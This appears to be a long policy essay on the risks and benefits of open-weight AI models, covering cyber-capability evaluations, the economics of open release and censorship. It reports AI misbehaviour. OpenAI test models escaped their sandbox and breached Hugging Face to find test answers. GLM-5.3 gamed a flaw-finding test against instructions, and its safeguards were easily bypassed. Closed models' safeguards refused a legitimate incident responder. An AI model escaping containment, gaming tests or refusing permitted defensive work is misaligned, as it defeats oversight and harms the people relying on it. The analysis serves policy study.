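K3's one success in ten runs is a small sample, but even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker. If the true rate is 10 percent and each run is independent, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent in ten runs and 90 percent in 22. On a real network, each failure risks alerting somebody, but a low success rate is less of a handicap when an attacker can try many weakly defended networks and does not mind which one is compromised.

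The joint assessment gives no estimate of how many months K3 lags behind closed models. Its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. AISI and CAISI also switched off the closed models' external filters to measure their full ability, so they compared K3 with versions of those models that the public cannot use.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

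In mid-August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. The company presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield", but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights afterwards.

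According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. Z.ai had the model practise finding flaws in simulated environments, so it intended some improvement at this. But Z.ai reports in the card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploitation.

Further training complicates estimates of marginal risk. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and two months of further training more than doubled its score for exploit development. Another organisation with enough skill and computing power might have done the same with its own copy. CAISI's July assessment fairly measured GLM-5.2 as published, but it could not show how much more capable the model could become with more training.

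ExploitBench makes a rough comparison possible, because both CAISI and Z.ai ran it.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, July 2026 (%) | Z.ai, August 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21 to 24 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41 | |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | | 54 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | | 78 |

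Where both tested the same model, their figures differ by no more than about three points, so Z.ai does not seem to have inflated its results. On this test, GLM-5.3 scored close to a closed model from April and far below the closed models from the summer. The models rank similarly on ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 tasks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130, Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

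GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, with 84.5 percent. Every model Z.ai listed scored between 77 and 85 percent, so first place means little.

### How people reacted to GLM-5.3

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the warning and suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, since K3 never managed to run its own code on a target in the July tests. That reply is weak because GLM-5.3 is much better than K3 at this kind of work.

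By early September anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.3. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

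Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution with Mythos Preview was justified, but the comparison fits the ExploitBench scores. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Argentine hosting company Donweb's blog, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview.

If those two models are roughly equal at building exploits, the lag for this ability was four to five months, depending on whether one counts to the announcement or to the release of the weights. AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. One of them largely repeated it, at least in exploit development, and did so about as quickly as GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February.

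In a joint report citing both assessments, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", especially cybersecurity. The statement is defensible, since four or five months is less than six. But the United States still had a lead, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already well ahead of GLM-5.3 when it was announced.

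### Tests from the autumn

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a way in, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. It never refused, and it completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Open-weight models may therefore lag further behind closed ones in sustained attacks than in building single exploits. That would agree with AISI's July results, but Irregular did not match GLM-5.3 to a particular closed model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model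 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The cheating in Pogorelec's headline affects how far the scores can be trusted. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helps to reveal what was changed. The model repeatedly did this even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also draw on memorised code in such tests. Scores for finding flaws in well-known software therefore probably overstate what all these models could do with a company's private code, and cutting off the internet during a test does not prevent this.

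Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞. That agrees with Z.ai's figures.

None of these tests compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models of late 2026. Closed developers kept releasing stronger models during the autumn, and neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a new lag figure that includes them. The lag of 4 to 7 months measured in July remains the best general estimate, but it applies to the middle of the year. The gap may have widened again since then, as it does whenever a closed developer releases a much stronger model, and an open-weight release can narrow it just as suddenly.

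### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

The calculations so far count only attackers. In the invented example, suppose software companies use the newly published model to find and repair flaws in their products, and the attackers' success rate falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. That leaves 15 break-ins, five fewer than before anyone had the model, so the model's marginal risk is negative.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points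 of failure.

In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei considers the opposite "at least as likely", worries most about biology, and wants the question answered by testing models before release.

The signatories have money at stake, as Anthropic does. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and several other signatories develop or host such models. The letter argues that defenders need capable models and so need the weights. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second does not follow from it, because a closed developer can also give defenders access. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and by its own account the chosen organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. The case for open weights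 in defence has to rest on the people whom such programmes leave out or serve badly.

### Cyber defence and the speed of repairs

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use much the same skill for different ends. A model that can find software flaws helps whichever side finds a flaw first. If the software's maker finds it first, one repair can protect every user who installs it, an advantage attackers cannot match.

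ExploitBench shows why it matters how quickly users install updates. The test gives a model the flawed version of a program and the official repair, and the model has to work backwards from the repair to an attack. A real attacker is in the same position on the day a company publishes an update. That attacker has little time if the target is a browser that updates itself within days, but a hospital or factory may take months to update, and until then the attacker can use the repair to work out how to break in. GLM-5.3 improved most at working backwards from a repair to an attack.

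Easier exploit development therefore favours well-run organisations over badly run ones as much as it favours attackers over defenders. It could leave large technology companies safer and small firms worse off. The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. Four to seven months may be enough to find the flaws in a major piece of software, but it is probably too short for every organisation that uses the software to install the fixes.

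### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their closed test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's working systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and they were looking for the answers to their test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

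Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and its security team then wanted AI help to work through the logs. The team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face said in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

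This is good evidence for one part of the letter. A legitimate defender needed help in an emergency, the closed services refused to give it, and an open-weight model was available. Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop legitimate defenders too, and any estimate of the harm closed models prevent should also count the harm these refusals cause.

The case does not show that wide access helps defenders on balance. Few victims of an attack have the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face also promotes open models and had signed the letter. The case also does not show that only open weights could have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations register for fuller access to their most cyber-capable models, and a security team that had registered in advance might not have met the same refusals. GLM-5.2 was good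 enough to read the logs, which is a different job from building exploits, so the case gives little reason to publish a model as strong in attack as GLM-5.3.

The model that broke in was closed, and its developer lost control of it without publishing anything, so restrictions on release would have made no difference to the breach itself.

### The South Korean banks

Attackers broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. At least seven financial institutions lost data on at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The breach at Shinhan Bank exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 of them. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

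Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that uses AI to scan a network for flaws and plan a route through it. ARTEX is made for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), CrowdStrike thought the motive was money, and the attacker used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, as well as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

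On 6 October the researcher Nathan Lambert, a well-known sceptic, argued that no one had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the more than a month since its weights became public, and that this weakened the case for a ban. Blanco summarised the argument on 7 October, the same day CrowdStrike's report weakened it. Even before that report, the lack of traced attacks was weak evidence, because victims often do not know which model an intruder used. Hugging Face, for example, did not know until OpenAI told it.

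The breaches show that a criminal was using GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release, but they are much weaker evidence of its marginal risk, because a list of tools does not establish how much each one contributed. Without GLM-5.3, the attacker would still have had ARTEX, a DeepSeek model and Grok 4.6, a closed model from the American company xAI. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attack would then have gone ahead unchanged or failed at one of the seven institutions.

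It also matters whether the attacker ran GLM-5.3 from downloaded weights or paid a host, which could have cut off access. An attacker who rented the model from Z.ai would not have needed the weights. The presence of Grok suggests that monitoring did not prevent the use of a closed model either, though the developer's records may help the police.

President Lee Jae Myung said people could now hack with AI "even without specialized skills". That may be true in general, but these attacks are weak evidence for it because the attacker is still unidentified and could be a professional.

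The banks have responded by hiring specialists and using AI to search for their own weak points. They had a strong reason to do so, because demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by 3 percent, from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won, between 30 September and 11 October (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*), though deposits move for other reasons too. Financial authorities were meanwhile considering whether to relax the rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that banks could use AI more in defence. These rules had held the defenders back even though both sides had access to capable models. An open-weight model run on a bank's own machines might fit such rules better than a service reached over the internet, which is a point in the letter's favour.

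### Biology

Biological attacks take longer to defend against than cyberattacks. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Building a defence would take years even in the best case, and Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, as an example of such a case. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and better models would speed up only some of that.

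Biology also has far fewer defenders than cybersecurity. Almost every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, and no vetting programme could reach them all. Governments know most of the laboratories that develop vaccines or track outbreaks, so a closed developer could realistically give those laboratories special access. The argument that defenders need open weights is therefore weaker for biology, at least for the small part of it that is most useful for weapons.

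The danger is also less well measured. AISI's lag study covers only cybersecurity, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the model's answers were right. On general science, GLM-5.2 was close to the best closed models, scoring 74.5 percent on a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 83 percent for Mythos Preview. But an attacker would also need laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and a model that answers exam questions well may not help much with those.

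The lag has been measured for hacking, at 4 to 7 months, but not for dangerous biology, so Amodei's asymmetry remains a plausible prediction. An error would do more harm in biology than in cybersecurity. A bad release in cybersecurity leads to break-ins that people can count and respond to, while in biology the first clear evidence of a large marginal risk could be an outbreak.

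## Competition, research and control of one's own systems

A rule that stops a harmful release also prevents any good the model would have done. Supporters of open weights claim three separate benefits, though they often present them as one: open weights lower prices and spread the use of AI, let outsiders study and improve models, and free users from depending on one supplier. The evidence for each is different, and a restriction could eliminate one benefit while barely affecting another.

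### Prices and adoption

Only the developer of a closed model, or a cloud company it licenses, can sell access to it, so the developer sets the price. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and because they sell nearly the same product, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the hardware. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports both patterns on OpenRouter, the marketplace for models. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, from Anthropic and its cloud partners, all at the same price. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23.

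Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on graduate-level science questions, yet closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and earned 96 percent of the revenue. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark. They estimate that users worldwide would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if all those customers had switched.

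Those savings are hypothetical. Nagle and Yue also estimated the value that open models did deliver, by calculating what their users would have paid for the cheapest closed equivalent, and got between $0.35 billion and $1.23 billion. Both estimates scale up from a marketplace with about one percent of world sales. The larger one also assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores, which Nagle and Yue doubt.

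Customers do seem to have other reasons for choosing closed models. Nathan Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on unfamiliar tasks. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 very large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. According to The Decoder, more than a third preferred closed models and mentioned faster improvement, data security and their own lack of AI staff. A company that runs its own model also pays for chips, engineers and testing instead of the developer's fee, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out.

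Adoption has risen quickly since then, at least among programmers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from the four leading American developers accounted for 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23 percent in July. Their traffic still almost tripled, because the total grew nearly eightfold. Cheap models therefore seem to have added new uses more than they displaced old ones. On another gateway, run by Vercel, the open-weight share rose from 28 percent on 24 June to 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

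Ordinary businesses are adopting open-weight models more slowly. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve these models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). The gateway figures probably overstate the change in the wider market, because gateways attract customers who find it easy to switch and counting tokens inflates the share of cheap models.

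Open weights do not guarantee a low price either. Taboga compares developers' prices around the launch of Kimi K3 and the cost of running each model through the same tests.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
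| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |

K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model, which offset part of its price advantage, and a closed model cost the least. Only Moonshot sold K3 at launch, so competition between hosts had not begun. K3's licence also requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which may weaken that competition.

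It is harder to tell whether open models force closed developers to cut their prices. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold prices down, but prices within each family of models barely moved during the months they studied.

### Research that needs the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the calculations inside it, alter some of them to see how its answers change, or train the model further and compare it with the original. Those who can only send the model questions are limited to studying its answers. Open weights also allow other people to repeat an experiment years later, whereas results from a closed model cannot be replicated once the developer retires that version.

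Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, set out to find which ways of using a model in research require its weights. They chose eight families of open models and reviewed 516 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned them, favouring the most cited. In 242 of the papers, the researchers had done something that required the weights. Miller and colleagues sorted the uses into eight kinds:

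- Prompting a model does not require its weights.
- Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly do, because closed developers offer only limited versions of either.
- Further pre-training, compression, combining models, modifying them and measuring how they run on particular hardware are impossible without the weights.

In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompting.

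This is good evidence that weights make more kinds of research possible. It is weaker evidence of how much that research is worth, or what share of all AI research would stop without open models, because Miller and colleagues searched for papers that used weights. Closed developers could also narrow the gap by giving researchers deeper access, which they withhold partly to protect their intellectual property.

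Outsiders improve models as well as studying them. After its July breach, the New York company Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese laboratory. According to Brookings, the company ran a version that Nvidia, an American chipmaker, had compressed to work faster.

Brookings also argues that open systems can be the basis for more secure ones because anyone can inspect them, and the signatories of NVIDIA's July letter compare open models with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send a repair to the project, which passes it on to users, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, though repairing a flaw is much harder than finding it.

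### Dependence on one supplier

A company that builds its product on a closed model takes the risk that the developer may raise the price, change how the model behaves or retire it. The developer may also lose permission to offer it. This happened to Fable 5's customers in June 2026, when an American government order led to an outage that lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

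Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep running it whatever happens to its developer. They can move it to a different host, or keep it on their own machines so that no outsider sees their data. Being able to leave a supplier has some value even to customers who stay, because the supplier has less freedom to raise prices. Taboga writes that one customer that left, the startup Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

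But the weights are only part of what most customers buy. Taboga lists the other parts, including software that connects the model to tools, search systems that supply current information, the chips, and a contract with somebody who is liable when things go wrong. A bank that downloads the weights gets none of these, so it will probably rent the model from a host and depend on that host instead. This dependence is milder if other hosts offer the same model. When Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking subscriptions for K3, would-be customers couldn't get the model elsewhere until Moonshot published the weights a week later.

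Users also remain dependent on the developer for the next version. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer. Developers who publish weights are therefore counting on later gains. If those gains don't come, they may stop publishing, leaving their users with a model that slowly falls behind.

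### The letter of 24 July 2026

Technology companies made all three claims in "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter published a week after K3's debut, amid reports of a possible ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The word "China" does not appear in the letter. Nvidia and the other signatories base their case on the history of open-source software, and write that American leadership depends more on spreading AI through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than on having one frontier model.

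They ask policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want governments to treat distillation as an ordinary technique and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, that defenders need capable models too, and that openness allows protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

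That last phrase is a weak point. If nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, a government that waits for demonstrated harm will act too late to prevent it, which matters most in biology. The signatories also do not say when a restriction would stop being premature. A company could sign the letter and still support mandatory testing of the strongest models, which may help explain why so many signed.

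Twenty-five organisations signed at first, on 24 July, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. OpenAI was among the 32 signatories in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day. Google joined over the weekend. PPC Land reported 77 signatories around 27 July, Willison reported 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 on 3 August. Microsoft later stopped adding names. The final list includes Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

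### Who gains from restriction, and who from openness

Anthropic's absence led to accusations that it was using safety to protect its business. The accusers included David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Kristian Stout makes a more general version of the charge in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), arguing that a ban on open-weight models would give a small group of American firms a legally protected market.

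Amodei accepted part of this on Anthropic's website on 27 July, writing that banning American businesses from using these models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He also agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. Instead of a ban, Anthropic wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models. Such a rule could still favour closed developers, because an open-weight model would have to pass the tests without outside filters.

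The signatories have commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia profits from selling chips, while Together AI and FriendliAI, which both signed, profit from hosting open models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter. The pattern isn't perfect, since OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell closed models. However, both also publish smaller open models, and signing committed them to very little. Amazon and Google signed despite having invested in Anthropic.

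An open release may hurt rival open-weight developers more than closed American ones. Around K3's debut, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers of open-weight models, fell 35 and 17 percent. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, fell by about 2 and 5 percent. Taboga warns that these futures may be thinly traded and that other news moved markets the same week. Still, the losses fit the view that K3 mainly threatened companies that sold a similar model and had few other products.

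A motive is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Nobody can recall published weights, for example, and that is true regardless of who points it out. If Anthropic's interests were enough to refute its warnings, Nvidia's would be enough to refute the letter, and the same reasoning would apply to almost everyone in the industry.

Motives matter more when only the interested party has seen the evidence, as with Anthropic's records of alleged distillation, than when anyone can look it up, as with prices. Findings that go against their authors' interests deserve some extra trust. Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter, but Wang and colleagues had written for the firm in January that an "emerging oligopoly" was still ahead. Nagle has a post at the Linux Foundation, another signatory, yet he and Yue found that open models had delivered only a small part of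 their possible savings.

### What a limit on the strongest models would cost

Most of the benefits that researchers have measured come from models that few people want to restrict. The models in Miller and colleagues' sample mostly have between 7 and 70 billion weights, small enough for a university to run on a few chips, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. The models behind Nagle and Yue's estimate of possible savings, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were among the best open ones of 2025 but are well behind those that alarmed governments in 2026. Even the signatories recommend keeping frontier models for "genuine frontier problems". Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A rule covering only a handful of the most capable models could therefore leave most of the cheap computing and academic research unaffected.

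A fixed limit on capability would cover more and more ordinary models, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller ones. OpenAI expects that even small open-weight models may one day cross its threshold for dangerous biology. A limit would also reduce competition where prices are highest, because an open model competes with a closed one only if customers see it as a substitute. The open model K3 cost 57 percent less than the closed Fable 5 to run through Taboga's tests, and few other open models could replace Fable 5 for demanding work.

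Some safety research needs strong models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a frontier model. Closed developers could meet part of this need by giving vetted researchers deeper access, but those researchers would then depend on the companies they were studying.

These are good reasons to keep a limit narrow and revise it often, but weaker reasons to publish every frontier model immediately. Nobody seems to have measured what the public would lose if developers released the weights of their strongest models six months later. Özcan and colleagues noted in February 2026 that few studies had examined the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they had to reason from figures for open science and open-source software.

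### Whether open models depend on closed ones

Open-weight developers may owe part of their progress to the closed models they compete with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, according to Taboga. If the accusations are true, K3 is cheap partly because Anthropic paid for some of the research behind it. Less spending on closed models would then eventually lead to weaker open ones.

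Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and used to advise the White House, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the frontier. A theoretical model in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives this some support. In the model, as the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight models roughly halves, closed models lose their value faster, and the companies that invested in them keep a smaller share of the benefit they create. But people who build software on AI models gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 percent of the industry's annual revenue.

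Stout replies that Linux copied many functions of Windows without ending investment in software, because the profits moved to cloud services and applications. If customers still want to pay for frontier models, free substitutes pose little threat to them. Investment so far supports Stout's view. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, sixteen months after DeepSeek published R1, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year. But these figures come from a boom, and a discouraging effect on investment might only become visible when funding is scarcer.

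Distillation is also unlikely to explain everything that open models can do. Suppose a student model has a small probability ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step of a task. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of departing from its teacher at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 percent in a task of ten steps and 63 percent in one of a hundred. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Taboga explains that after a departure the student may face a situation that the teacher's examples do not cover, whereas a model that has practised the task itself has learned to recover from its own mistakes. A student can still do well on short benchmarks, but an open-weight model that handles long tasks well has probably had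 a lot of practice of its own. Z.ai reports that it trained GLM-5.3 in this way.

Open models probably depend on closed ones to some extent, but keeping weights private would be an odd remedy, since a company can distil Claude and sell the result as a closed model. Stout argues that the developer of the copied model is best placed to stop this, because it can see fraudulent accounts and unusual query patterns on its own service.

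## Censorship and free speech

Supporters of open weights make a political argument as well as an economic one: a model that anyone can run is harder for a government or a company to censor. Critics reply that the leading open-weight models come from China, where the law requires developers to censor them. Both points are true, because people use the word "censorship" for three different things in this debate:

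- A state makes developers train approved views into their models.
- A company controls what its closed model will tell people, sometimes under government pressure.
- A government forbids a developer to publish weights.

Openly released models spread the views trained into them to users abroad, but those users can also change those views. Open release gives people an alternative to closed services whose answers someone else controls. It doesn't help against a ban on publishing model weights, which developers have to fight in court or in the legislature.

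### Views trained into Chinese models

Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values" and forbid output that damages the national image or undermines national unity. According to Financial Times reporting cited in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), officials enforce these rules by reviewing a model's training data and its answers to test questions. Developers prepare by deleting problematic text and compiling lists of sensitive words, such as "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking name for Xi Jinping.

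A developer can apply censorship rules in a filter outside the weights or in training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1 in Mandarin, through DeepSeek's own programming interface, on 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones for comparison. In one type of censorship it recorded, the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Anyone who downloads R1 avoids that filter, but *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that traced R1's censorship to the weights as well, so some of it remains in the downloaded model.

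In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo reported that R1 refused about 85 percent of roughly 1,360 prompts on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. This is the best-known figure for R1, but it does not measure how often the model refuses political questions in general.

Refusal counts can also mislead because a cautious model refuses many requests that have nothing to do with China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to correct for this. The researchers gave four Chinese and four American models 116 harmful requests in English, half of them political, with the two halves matched for severity. They then compared the gap between the two groups of models on political requests with the gap on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Chinese models refuse 70 percent of political requests and 50 percent of the rest, and the American models 40 and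 45 percent. The specifically political difference is

(70 − 40) − (50 − 45) = 25 percentage points

and the other 5 points of the political gap reflect general caution. Eight models are a small sample for this. There are 70 ways to pick four of them and call those four Chinese, so even the most extreme result possible would turn up by chance once in 70 times.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, uses a simpler check. It compares how often each model complies with requests about harmless political claims and with requests about criticisms of China found in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. For ten of the 19 models, the compliance rate on China was either no lower or lower by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on China (83 percent) than on the harmless claims (70 percent). For two Chinese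 laboratories, *InfoOps Bench* concludes that censorship explained part of what looked like a safety result. A model that refuses every request about Xinjiang will also refuse to write false propaganda about it, and a simple safety score would count that refusal in its favor.

What DeepSeek refuses to answer also depends on the language of the question, so an audit in one language would miss part of the censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek often refused Chinese political topics in both English and Chinese. It more often refused questions about freedom of speech and liberalism in China when asked in English, and questions about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when asked in Chinese.

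Newer models may refuse less and slant more. The audit of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, describes a move from refusing to "reframing", in which the model answers in the state's terms. It found that the prompt's language and the model's country of origin had independent effects. Reframing is harder to measure than refusal, since somebody has to judge what a fair answer would have been. It is probably also more effective as censorship, because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

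### Retraining to remove the slant

Open weights allow other people to correct a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 and published the result as R1 1776. By its own account, it had experts pick about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. Perplexity reported that the new model answered freely and was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original.

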